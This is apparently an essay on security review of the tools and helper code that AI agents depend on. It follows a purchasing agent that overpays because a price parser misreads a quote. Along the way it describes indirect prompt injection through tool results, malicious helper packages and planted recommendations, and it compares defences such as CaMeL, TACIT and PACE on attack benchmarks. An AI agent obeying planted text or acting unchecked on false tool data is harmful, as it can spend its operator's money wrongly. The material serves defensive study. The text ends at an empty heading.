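# Security review of the tool and helper code that AI agents depend on

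## How data from outside reaches an agent's decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results in a loop. Businesses use agents to answer mail, write code, query databases and pay bills. While working, an agent gets most of its information about the world through ordinary software that fetches web pages, unpacks files, converts currencies or extracts prices from suppliers' messages. Security review of this software means searching for faults that could lead the agent to take harmful actions, whether an attacker exploits them or someone triggers them by accident.

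Developers often run tool and helper code in a sandbox. A sandbox can stop a currency converter from opening files or reaching the network, so the converter cannot steal or delete anything. But the converter can still return a wrong number, and its sandbox does not stop the agent from acting on that number with the agent's own permissions, which may include sending money.

In December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, where programmers fix in advance the path that models and tools follow, from agents, where the model directs its own process and chooses its tools as it goes. A reviewer can tell where each value in a workflow ends up by reading the code. In an agent, the action taken on a value depends on the model's judgement, so the reviewer also has to consider what the model might do with it.

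### Models, orchestrators, tools and helpers

A language model does not run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the structure of their inputs and outputs, and the model decides when to request one.

The orchestrator, the program around the model, first sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by name, often a wrapper around an outside API (application programming interface, the set of requests that one organisation's computers accept from other people's programs). The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the fields and types a message must have. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The orchestrator parses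 the request, runs the function and sends back the output, called the tool result, usually as text. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or finishes.

Anthropic notes that Claude receives a tool's schema and result but never its implementation. If the tool contains a bug, the model can detect it only from the output, which may look normal.

Who can read a tool's code depends on who wrote it. Application developers write and run most of the tools in use. For a few common operations, such as shell commands and file editing, Anthropic publishes the schema and the developer supplies the code that carries out the operation. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers, where customers can see the results but not the code that produced them.

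Tools and the orchestrator depend on helper functions, such as parsers, unit converters and routines that format dates. The model has no list of these functions and does not call them by name. Developers write some of them and install many more in packages written by strangers.

Tools increasingly come from strangers too. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. MCP is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host, which is the application the model works in, keeps the whole conversation, enforces security policy and handles user consent, so it does much of the orchestrator's job. Inside the host, one client talks to each server. A server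 can be a local process or a remote service, and it may wrap somebody else's API. One stated design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build. That widens the choice of tools, but it also means that a host's developer may know nothing about who wrote a given server or how carefully they worked.

### A purchase that goes wrong

Suppose a company has a purchasing agent with two tools. The first, `get_quote`, requests a price and an invoice number from a supplier's API. The second, `pay_invoice`, takes a supplier's name and an invoice number and pays whatever amount the invoice shows. The agent has to collect quotes for the same goods from three suppliers and pay the cheapest supplier's invoice.

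Supplier A quotes 980 euros, supplier B 1,040 and supplier C 1,250. C writes its price as "1.250,00", as is common in much of continental Europe, where a point groups the thousands and a comma marks the decimals. `get_quote` contains a helper function, `parse_price`, written for English notation. It deletes commas and reads the rest as a decimal number, so B's "1,040.00" correctly becomes 1040, but C's "1.250,00" becomes "1.25000", which is 1.25.

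The agent compares 980, 1,040 and 1.25, picks C and pays its invoice. The company has spent 1,250 euros, 270 more than the lowest offer.

`parse_price` has no permissions. It is a pure function, meaning it has no side effects and its result depends only on its arguments. The payment tool holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. This one allows a single payment of at most 5,000 euros to a supplier on the company's list. The agent made one payment of 1,250 euros to C, which is on the list, so nothing forbidden happened. The capability limited who could be paid and how much, which is all a capability guarantees.

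An attentive clerk would question a price of 1.25 next to 980 and 1,040, and a model might too. But the mistake can be harder to spot. Suppose C charges 950 euros for the goods and 300 for freight, listed in separate fields, and the helper reads only the first field. The agent then compares 980, 1,040 and 950, which all look plausible, so it picks C again and loses the same 270 euros.

### The price of supplier C, stage by stage

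Eight stages lie between C's database and the company's bank account, and the code at each has its own authors.

| Stage | Who wrote the code | C's price at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Supplier C, or the firm that sold C its shop software | "1.250,00" |
| Transport | Authors of network libraries and of the servers in between | "1.250,00", inside a message |
| Parser | The purchasing company, or the author of a package it installed | 1.25 |
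| Validation | The purchasing company or its MCP software, using a schema | 1.25, a valid number |
| Conversion to text | Developers of the tool and the orchestrator | "price in euros: 1.25" |
| The model's choice | Nobody wrote a rule; the model's developer trained it | "C is the cheapest" |
| Arguments of the next call | The model generates them, the orchestrator's code parses them | C's name and invoice number |
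| Effect | The purchasing company, then its bank | 1,250 euros leave the account |

In the example, C's text was correct in a common notation. But C's system could have supplied a stale price, a price in cents or a price without tax, and an intruder could have changed the price. The company that runs the agent can seldom read the code in such a system and may learn of a change to it only when something breaks.

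If the connection is encrypted, data is unlikely to be falsified in transit, but it may have been wrong when the provider sent it. Responses can also be cut short or come from an outdated cache. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, requests are sent without a session, and any instance of a server may answer them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If an operator has updated only some of those instances, the same request can get different answers.

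The parser introduces the error here. A parser turns bytes or text into structured values and rejects input that does not fit the format, but `parse_price` does only the first part. It should have rejected a string in which a comma follows a point. Number formats permit more than one reading, so two parsers can each look sensible and still disagree. `parse_price` turns a correct but ambiguous price into a precise but wrong one and discards the original characters, which are the only clue to the mistake. No later stage can recover the correct price unless somebody kept the raw text.

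Schema validation catches only some of the bad data a tool can return. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets an MCP tool declare an output schema. If it does, the server must return results that conform to the schema, and the client should validate them. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a client may skip the check. The specification's sample weather tool has a schema that requires a numeric "temperature" field, but only the field's description specifies Celsius, and a schema validator does not test descriptions. Another sample on the same page reports 72°F for New York, and 72 would pass validation if it were put in the Celsius field. A price of 1.25 passes in the same way. A rule that rejects quotes below 100 euros would have stopped it, but writing such a rule requires knowledge of the goods. Ranges and units are part of what engineers call the API contract,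 which is everything a caller relies on in an interface, and a schema usually records only part of that contract.

Next, the software has to convert the value into a form the model can read. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* treats formatting results and signalling errors as the job of the orchestrator's developer. Careless code here can drop a unit, truncate a long list or swap two labels. If it leaves the error flag unset, a failed call can look like an empty answer. Under MCP, a tool that returns structured content should also return it as text for older clients. One of the specification's samples pairs a structured list of two users with an English sentence about them. The schema covers only the structured copy, so a host that validates that copy but gives the model the sentence has shown the model text it did not check.

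The model then chooses what to do. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways things can go wrong between agent and tool: the model can pick the wrong tool, pass unsafe arguments, trust malicious output or combine plausible calls into an unsafe sequence. In the purchase, the model picks the right tools, uses them in the right order and does the arithmetic correctly, but it trusts one output that it should have doubted.

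The false number does not appear in the next call, because `pay_invoice` receives only C's name and an invoice number, both correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the general problem with the example of an agent that reads a web page and then sends an email. A flat log shows both events, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. The purchasing agent's log would likewise show three quotes and a payment, but not how the quotes led to the payment. If `pay_invoice` had taken the amount as an argument, the agent would have sent C 1.25 euros, and a complaint from C's bookkeeper would have exposed the fault.

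In the last stage, the agent's decision takes effect. Jing and colleagues treat the step from decision to action as a separate boundary, where a system should be able to check, delay or block an action before it has consequences. MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that clients show the call's inputs beforehand. An employee who sees "pay supplier C" and an invoice number has little reason to object. The prompt helps only if it also shows the invoiced amount next to the three quotes.

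### Instructions and false facts

Harmful content in a tool result comes in two kinds, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

Prompt injection is text in data that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user or developer. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call it indirect when the instruction is in external content, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, and the application puts it into the prompt. Supplier C could try this by telling purchasing agents in its product description to choose C at any price.

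A false tool result is well formed and contains no instructions, but its content is wrong because of a bug or an attack. The figure 1.25 is an example. The agent still pursues the user's goal, which it may abandon under an injection, but it relies on bad evidence. Tao and Yin (2026) make the same distinction in *When Tools Silently Lie*. In their example, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The source table lists store B with 450,000 dollars, but the tool returns that amount under store A's name. There is no error message and the amount itself is correct, so the agent could only discover the wrong label by checking the source rows. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also classifies misinformation separately from indirect prompt injection, which it defines as depending on embedded instructions.

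The two problems need different defenses. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as information and not as commands. A model could follow that rule perfectly and still pay supplier C, since 1.25 is information. The same passage allows that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. This is sensible, because an agent that recomputed every result would have little use for tools. It also means that an agent may accept a wrong result from a helper that has been reliable in the past.

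Filters have a similar gap. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes to remove planted sentences by cutting each result down to the value the agent needs, in the format it expects. A wrong price such as 1.25 would still pass, because it has the expected format. The proposal also includes logical checks on the values, and a sensible lower limit would catch 1.25, but not the 950 in the freight example. The filter is also a parser, so it can misread numbers itself.

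An agent also cannot ignore everything that comes from outside. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that requires the code it has just sent to the user's inbox. This request is an instruction in a tool result, and the agent has to follow it to finish the job.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) reject wording as the test for an injection. They count planted content as an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In their example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence states that the authorised total is $1,074.99. This statement contains no instruction, but it counts as an injection under their definition because the buyer has no authority to determine the refund. A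 false claim about something the source does have authority to determine is misinformation instead, and detecting it ordinarily requires independent evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' test is a good way to decide which source an agent should believe. In the purchase, the authority on C's price is C. If C's API gave a false price, the agent would have asked the right source and still got a wrong answer, and only something independent, such as the invoice, could correct it. The scheme does not cover `parse_price`, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the tools' own code is trustworthy and that only the content passing through it may be hostile. That assumption is a reasonable way to isolate one problem for study, but it leaves the code itself for others to check. As they acknowledge, most work on the subject keeps to the narrower sense of injection, in which the model mistakes planted text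 for an instruction.

### Bugs, corrupted providers and malicious helpers

The figure 1.25 could have arisen in other ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The error described above comes from an unintentional bug. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit or accidentally trigger, and reserve "attack" for the intentional act of an adversary, so `parse_price` was vulnerable before anyone knew of the fault. A supplier who notices that the continental notation wins orders has a strong incentive to adopt it, and can do so without breaking into anything or sending false information.

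The provider itself may also be corrupted. If C is dishonest or an intruder has compromised its API, the API may return a price of 940 when the invoice asks for 1,250. The helper reads 940 correctly, so a review of `parse_price` would find nothing wrong. The remedy is to compare the quote with the invoice before the agent pays.

A malicious helper is written to return false data, and it runs inside the company's own program. For example, a popular package's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, might publish a version of `parse_price` that cuts a third off any price from one particular supplier. The attack only has to return a wrong number, which requires no network or file access, so a sandbox has nothing to block. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list signed artifacts, sandboxing, dependency scanning and reproducible builds as defenses against supply-chain adversaries. A signature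 shows who published the code, and a reproducible build shows that the program matches its source, but somebody still has to read the source to check what the code does.

The model cannot distinguish between errors from a corrupted provider, a malicious helper and a bug, because it receives only a number, with no record of where it came from. A corrupted provider or malicious helper can plant instructions as easily as false facts. A bug will hardly ever create an instruction, but it may let one through, for example when a parser that should return a number fails to recognise the format and passes on free text.

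### Which code to review first

In a security review, people, often using automated tools, examine code and the assumptions behind it for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger. They then estimate the harm and decide on a repair. This differs from ordinary testing mainly in the choice of inputs. Testing `parse_price` with the quotes from A and B gives two correct answers, but a reviewer looks for an input that produces a wrong answer without an error, and then asks what the agent would do with that answer. The reviewer is checking integrity, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang extend to the correctness of retrieved context, tool arguments and outputs.

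Few teams can review everything they install, so they have to decide what to review first. For faults like the one in `parse_price`, which cost the company 270 euros, the critical path is a better guide than the breadth of the code's permissions. Teams often start with the code that has the widest permissions, which would put `parse_price` last. The critical path is the code that a datum must pass through before it can determine an agent's action. In the purchase, it runs through the network call in `get_quote`, then `parse_price`, the schema check, the code that formats the result, the orchestrator's reading of the model's request, and `pay_invoice`. A module that draws a chart of monthly spending is not on the path.

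Code on the path deserves review first because a false value there can do harm up to the limit of the agent's permissions, whatever the code's own permissions are. Confining the helper more tightly does not reduce that harm. Reviewing this code also often takes little effort. `parse_price` might run to ten lines, and because it is a pure function, a reviewer can test it without setting up a bank or a supplier. Code off the path can also be dangerous. A charting module with network access might leak the company's data, but confinement helps there by removing the network access.

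The task determines which code is on the path, so the path can change even when the code does not. If the company tells its agent to prefer fast delivery, the helper that reads dates joins the path. Because the model selects which parts of a result to use, a reviewer cannot safely exclude any field that reaches it. If the suppliers' answers include a customer rating, the code that reads the rating is also on the path, even though nobody asked the agent to consider it.

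## What capability restrictions guarantee, and what they leave open

The purchasing company lost 270 euros even though `parse_price` had no permissions and the payment capability was narrow. Several research groups now build agents around capabilities, and some offer proofs about what code can access. To see how much these proofs help against a false value, assume that the confinement works perfectly, so that no helper escapes its sandbox and nobody forges a permission.

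### Object capabilities and the confused deputy

Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Hardy made the best-known argument for them in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a system directory called SYSX and had permission to write there because it kept statistics in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it sufficient and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

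The compiler is the confused deputy of the title. The user supplied only a name, and the operating system applied the compiler's authority to it. GNU's *confused deputy* page traces the problem to the separation of designation (identifying a resource) from authorization (granting the right to use it). A capability combines the two. If users had been required to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, the attack would have failed, because an ordinary user has no capability for the billing file.

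Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, is concerned more broadly that separately written programs may damage one another when they are combined to cooperate. In the object-capability model, code can act on a resource only through a reference it holds. It may hold the reference from the start, create the resource itself, or receive the reference from other code that already has it. The classical model has no global objects through which any code can reach the disk or the network. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, judge access control by how well it distributes the rights needed for cooperation while limiting the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities.

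The purchasing agent's payment capability names the suppliers and grants the right to pay them in one reference, so designation and authorization are not separated as they are in Hardy's story. The agent uses a capability it is supposed to have, for a purpose the company approves, but it relies on a wrong number. Capabilities prevent confusion about whose authority a program is using, but they were not designed to check whether the program's information is true.

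### TACIT: capabilities that a compiler can check

TACIT, built by Odersky and colleagues at EPFL, is a good test of what capability restrictions can guarantee. The agent writes short Scala 3 programs and submits them through MCP. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that could use a capability it was not granted. Programs that pass can reach files, processes and the network only through one library.

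The check relies on capture sets. In TACIT, the type of a value includes a capture set, which lists the capabilities that the value may retain. A function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `{f}` is the capture set and `Unit` means that the function returns nothing of interest. The set may include capabilities that the function never uses, but it must include every capability that the function does use. A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a plain arrow. For example, `parse_price`, which converts text to a decimal number, would have the type `String -> BigDecimal`.

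The type `String -> BigDecimal` guarantees that a function cannot send the quote to a competitor or alter the company's files, whoever wrote it. But the function can still return the wrong number, since one that returns 1.25 for every input has the same type as a correct parser.

Capture sets also limit how long a capability lasts. A program requests access to a directory and receives a capability that is valid only inside one block of code. If the block returns a function that still refers to the directory, that function's capture set includes the capability, so the compiler rejects the program.

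TACIT adds a wrapper called `Classified` to protect secrets. Files in protected directories arrive inside it, and the agent can process their contents only through the method `map`, which accepts pure functions and wraps their results again. A pure function cannot leak what it reads. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user's terminal shows the contents, while the agent receives a row of asterisks. The agent can also send wrapped text to a separate, trusted model and get a wrapped answer back, so it can have a secret contract summarised without reading it.

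In ordinary Scala, a program could evade these checks through features such as unchecked type casts and reflection, which lets a program look up and call code by name while running. TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which forbids these features and allows only library code that is itself safe. When library code needs the forbidden features for harmless reasons, its programmer can mark it `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then accepts it as safe without checking.

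Odersky and colleagues describe a cache that stores a function's earlier results in a variable the compiler does not track. The programmer has to verify that the variable holds only those results and that the function always gives the same result for the same argument. If such a cache stored quotes under the supplier's name instead of the full text of the quote, it would return last week's price for supplier C. A reviewer who looked only for leaks would pass this cache because it leaks nothing. A reviewer with more time can search for the `@assumeSafe` marks to find the places where the guarantee depends on a person's care.

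The rest of the trusted code is fairly small. The reusable library has about 1,000 lines, and the layer that presents a set of tools to the agent takes a few hundred lines per domain. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs of soundness, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still lacks a corresponding argument.

The main experiment had an agent work on a software project that contained a directory of secrets. It paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets outright or posed as somebody entitled to them. Each of two models went through all 131 trials with and without the wrapper. With it, neither model ever disclosed a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Both models also completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper than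 without it.

Writing typed programs also reduced task performance little, if at all. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, the one model tested scored 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

All the safety trials measured whether secrets leaked. No tool returned a false value in any of them, so the perfect score is evidence about confidentiality but not about integrity, which failed in the purchase. Odersky and colleagues write that TACIT prevents untrusted content from producing actions that violate the agent's capabilities, but not from influencing the agent, and they list correctness among their non-goals.

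They go too far in arguing that an injection causes real harm only if it moves private data to an unauthorised destination or triggers a capability the agent wasn't granted. An agent that obeys a planted instruction to choose supplier C discloses nothing private and uses only the payment capability it was given, but the company still loses 270 euros.

### The worst permitted loss

Let *h* be a pure helper that returns a value *v* from *V*, the set of values that pass the schema and any further checks. The agent uses a rule π to choose its action, π(*v*). Let *A* be the set of actions that capabilities permit, and let *L*(*a*) be the loss from action *a* relative to the best available action.

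Because *h* is pure, it can affect the world only through *v*. Capabilities ensure that π(*v*) lies in *A*. Purity places no condition on *v* itself, so a hostile *h* may return whichever member of *V* does the most damage. The loss is therefore at most

max over *v* in *V* of *L*(π(*v*)) ≤ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*a*).

A company would like to know the left side, but it depends on π, the behaviour of a trained model, which nobody wrote down and which may vary between runs. Experiments in which tools return false results can estimate π for particular cases. Without knowledge of π, the only guarantee is the right side, the worst loss that the capabilities permit.

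The right side does not include the permissions of *h*, so confining a pure helper further does not change the bound.

In the purchase, *A* contains any single payment of up to 5,000 euros to a listed supplier, and the best offer is 980 euros from supplier A. If the helper reports a low price for supplier C and C then invoices 5,000 euros, the agent pays it, and the company loses 5,000 − 980 = 4,020 euros if C delivers the goods. If C delivers nothing, the company still has to buy them elsewhere and loses the full 5,000 euros.

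The worst case requires both a false value from the helper and an inflated invoice. If the three suppliers invoice honestly, a hostile helper can only steer the agent to a payment of 980, 1,040 or 1,250 euros, so the loss is at most 270 euros. The limit of 4,020 euros applies to each capability, so a company that issues a new one every week risks that amount every week.

Some restrictions tighten the bound, and others stop the original bug without tightening it. The table's worst case assumes that the helper and C are both hostile and that C delivers.

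| Restriction | Loss from the `parse_price` bug | Worst permitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of up to 5,000 euros | 270 | 4,020 |
| One payment of up to 1,500 euros | 270 | 520 |
| One payment of up to 1,100 euros | 0, payment refused | 120 |
| Up to 5,000, and quotes must lie between 100 and 1,500 | 0, quote refused | 4,020 |
| Up to 5,000, and the invoice may not exceed the quote | 0, payment refused | 4,020 |
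| Up to 5,000, with both of these rules | 0, quote refused | 520 |

The range check makes *V* smaller, but a hostile helper can still report 950 for C, which is within the range, and C can then invoice 5,000. The rule that compares the invoice with the quote makes *A* smaller. It stops the bug, the forgotten freight charge and a dishonest C that quotes 940, but it fails if the helper falsifies all three quotes, for example as 5,200 for A, 5,300 for B and 5,000 for C. With both rules in force, the helper can raise A and B to 1,500 and C to just below that, so the loss cannot exceed 520. A plain payment limit of 1,500 is simpler and gives the same worst case, but it does not stop the ordinary bug.

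Shrinking *V* helps most when very few values remain. A team can't test an agent on every decimal number, but if a helper can return only one of three currency codes, the team can run the agent several times on each and estimate the left side of the inequality directly.

There is also a limit to how far *A* can shrink, because it must contain every action that would be right in some situation the agent has to handle, and some of those actions may be wrong in other situations. The agent is supposed to choose a supplier, and next month supplier C may really be the cheapest at 1,250 euros. As long as the agent is allowed to pay C that amount when it is the best offer, a false value can lead it to do so when supplier A asks 980. To remove the last 270 euros of risk by restricting capabilities alone, the company would have to stop letting the agent choose the supplier.

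*A* can also shrink over time. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that keep access to a file long after the subtask that required it. Its system, PORTICO, grants such access through a temporary handle and cancels it when a predefined event closes the subtask. In controlled tests, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an old handle, while an otherwise identical system without cancellation allowed all 10. These scripted tests show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse old access in practice.

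PORTICO itself can depend on tool results. In the running example, a passing test closes the subtask. If the test-reporting code reported a failure when the test had passed, the access would stay open.

### CaMeL, provenance and endorsement

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), Debenedetti and colleagues presented another design, CaMeL. It uses two language models, which Tallam and Miller describe in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, and a quarantined model reads untrusted content and extracts values from it in a required format. Each value carries a label with its provenance and rules on who may access it, and every tool call must pass a policy check that can use the labels. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, although they are notes attached to data, not references that grant a right to act.

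For the purchase, the privileged model would write a short program that fetches three quotes, finds the lowest and pays that supplier's invoice. It writes this before any supplier's text arrives, so a sentence planted in C's product description cannot add a second payment or call another tool. The design also makes review easier because part of the rule π is now visible as code, and anyone can read that the agent will pay whoever has the lowest number. However, the lowest number is still 1.25, so the program would pay the supplier with that number.

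The policy check does not settle the matter either, because of a problem that predates agents. Information-flow integrity requires that untrusted data not influence trusted decisions. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused-deputy attacks and works out its relation to this kind of integrity. Applied strictly to the purchase, integrity would forbid the payment, since suppliers' quotes are untrusted and determine who gets paid, but an agent that ignored the quotes would be useless.

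The usual solution is endorsement, in which a program checks an untrusted value and from then on treats it as trusted. In the purchase, `parse_price` and the schema check would do this by taking C's text, labeled "untrusted, from C", and returning the number 1.25, labeled "checked". Endorsement removes the one warning a later stage might have acted on. A provenance label records where a value came from, which helps an investigator afterwards, but true and false values from the same supplier carry the same label.

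The more recent *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. Immediately before each tool call runs, PACE traces which data could have influenced it and compares its effects with an authority derived only from the user's authenticated request. That authority can include a budget and an expiry date. If the user had written "spend at most 1,100 euros", the worst loss in the purchase would fall to 120 euros without anyone changing the payment tool.

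Li and colleagues prove that the effects of an approved call stay within the agent's authority. The proof assumes that the declared validators meet their contracts, so it no longer applies if a validator misreads continental prices. They tested an adaptive attacker on 30 goals outside the agent's authority, and it achieved none of them. These goals did not include overpaying an approved supplier, which is within the agent's authority. The experiments also used a more permissive configuration than the one the paper's strongest guarantees cover.

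CaMeL's published results also concern injections. They come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool outputs. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on this benchmark. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on the same tasks and compared their results with CaMeL's published ones. The table gives the share of user tasks completed.

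| Domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system let one attack succeed in 1,926 trials. Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates comparable, but this overstates TACIT's results in the workspace and Slack tasks with o4-mini-high. In TACIT's one failure, a user asked for a booking at hotel A, and an attacker had planted a recommendation of hotel B in A's reviews. The agent booked A but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of B as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues blame the benchmark's crude text matching, and they have a point, since the agent did what the user asked. But the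 planted recommendation still reached the user through a channel that the policy allowed.

Li and colleagues got much worse results for CaMeL when they ran it on newer models. In the most successful group of AgentDojo attacks, 0.3% succeeded against a Qwen model, 28% against a DeepSeek model and 36% against an OpenAI model. These figures leave out the less successful groups of attacks, and they come from the makers of a competing system. They are also hard to reconcile with a design in which planted text cannot change the plan, so Li and colleagues may have configured CaMeL or counted successes differently. An independent group should repeat the test before anyone relies on either set of results.

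Other researchers have described limits of the design. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL trusts the user's own prompt, needs a policy function for every tool, and does not close side channels such as the number of times a loop runs. Odersky and colleagues object that a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary language. The most important limit for helper code is that CaMeL assumes tools do what they are declared to do, as Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*.

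### Four integrity properties, and a false price that satisfies them

Qu and colleagues want a definition of security that covers the whole way from a user's request to its execution, tools included. They propose four properties:

- **Instruction Integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- **Data Flow Integrity:** data in tool arguments respects rules about its provenance, so that sensitive data, for example, does not reach an unauthorised destination.
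- **Judgment Integrity:** untrusted data does not distort the agent's decisions.
- **Tool Integrity:** every component keeps to its declared interface and documented behaviour.

They claim that the four together are sufficient to stop an adversary from compromising an agent. They argue that at each step an agent either reasons, constructs an action or executes one, and that Judgment Integrity protects the reasoning, Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity protect the construction, and Tool Integrity protects the execution. This is a position paper, and it supports the claim only with this argument.

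The earlier purchase is a counterexample. C's API quotes 940 euros, but its invoice is for 1,250, and the agent pays C. Instruction Integrity holds because the user asked the agent to pay the cheapest supplier. Data Flow Integrity holds because C's name and invoice number go to the payment tool, where they belong. Every tool has also worked as documented.

That leaves Judgment Integrity, which Qu and colleagues define by a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. An adversary adds some content δ to the data. The decision must stay the same,

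*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

for every δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it does not change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Their example is a scientific paper that praises itself, which should not earn it a better review. A price is different. If C's quote changes from 1,250 to 940, a correct reasoner who sees the quotes changes the answer from A to C. The change is relevant to the task, the formula does not apply to it, and all four properties hold while the company loses 270 euros.

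If "correct" in Qu and colleagues' definition meant correct about the world, no agent could have Judgment Integrity and also do its job. Under that reading, the agent violated the property when it chose C, because C will really charge 1,250, which makes A the right answer and C's false quote irrelevant. But an agent that sees the same quotes of 980, 1,040 and 940 should choose C if C is honest and A if C is lying. *J* depends only on the request and the data, which are identical in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs something that is not in *d*, such as the invoice.

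The wording of Tool Integrity may cover a helper that deliberately returns false values. A version of `parse_price` that secretly cuts one supplier's prices by a third departs from its documented behaviour. But Qu and colleagues ask the system to prevent hidden side effects, such as reading unrelated files or contacting undeclared servers, and a false return value is not a side effect. To enforce the property, they discuss static analysis, sandboxing and running tools under observation. They concede that sandboxing cannot prevent unintended actions within the permissions it grants. Observation could reveal the false price, but only if the observer knows the correct one. An accidental bug may fall outside the property altogether. If `parse_price` is documented as reading English notation, it behaves as documented when it turns "1.250,00" into 1.25.

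The first step of the case analysis wrongly assumes that reasoning fails only when irrelevant material distorts it, which leaves out sound reasoning from false evidence. The four properties are still a useful checklist, and by Qu and colleagues' own assessment no existing defence satisfies all of them. To be sufficient, the list would also have to require that the values on which the agent bases its decision be true or independently confirmed, which no restriction on permissions can ensure.

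### The case for bounded harm

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) defend capabilities well against these objections in *LACUNA*, which describes a later system from the same group at EPFL. They write that untrusted text will inevitably influence the model once it reaches the prompt, and they limit what that influence can do rather than try to prevent it.

Confinement prevents a malicious `parse_price` from copying the company's bank credentials, which a thief could use to empty the account. Even if the supplier is also dishonest, the company can lose at most 4,020 euros, or 5,000 if the goods never arrive. This limit holds for every model, every input, and attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Reviewers cannot guarantee as much because they miss some faults. But the limit depends on the confinement being sound, which is why a team of reviewers attacked a capability-confined web browser in 2002.

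How much the protection reduces agents' performance is less certain than the first results suggested. On τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with its stronger model, while the same model with ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as on par, but the difference is about one task in seven, which would matter to a company using the agent. LACUNA requires more of the model than TACIT does, because the model also writes the code that controls the agent's own steps, so simpler designs may not have the same loss. PACE reduced the agents' usefulness by at most three percentage points over full benchmarks, but in a smaller paired test on one benchmark the share of completed tasks fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

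The reply justifies confinement, but not leaving a pure helper unreviewed. Review can save more when the permitted loss is larger. An agent that may spend 50 euros a month on stationery hardly needs an audit of its number parser. For the purchasing agent, a possible loss of 4,020 euros makes it worth spending an hour reviewing ten lines of `parse_price`.

Each company's capabilities limit only that company's loss, so the author of a popular package can still cause a large total loss. If 1,000 companies install the same helper and it favours the same supplier in each, a loss of 270 euros per company adds up to 270,000 euros, even though no single capability has permitted more than one ordinary payment.

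## Why parsers misread data

`parse_price` should have returned an error for text outside the notation its programmer had in mind, but it returned a number. Many security faults in parsers take this form. Researchers have developed a general account of them called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. It treats the messages a program accepts as a language, which someone should define before anyone writes the parser.

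### Check the whole input before acting on it

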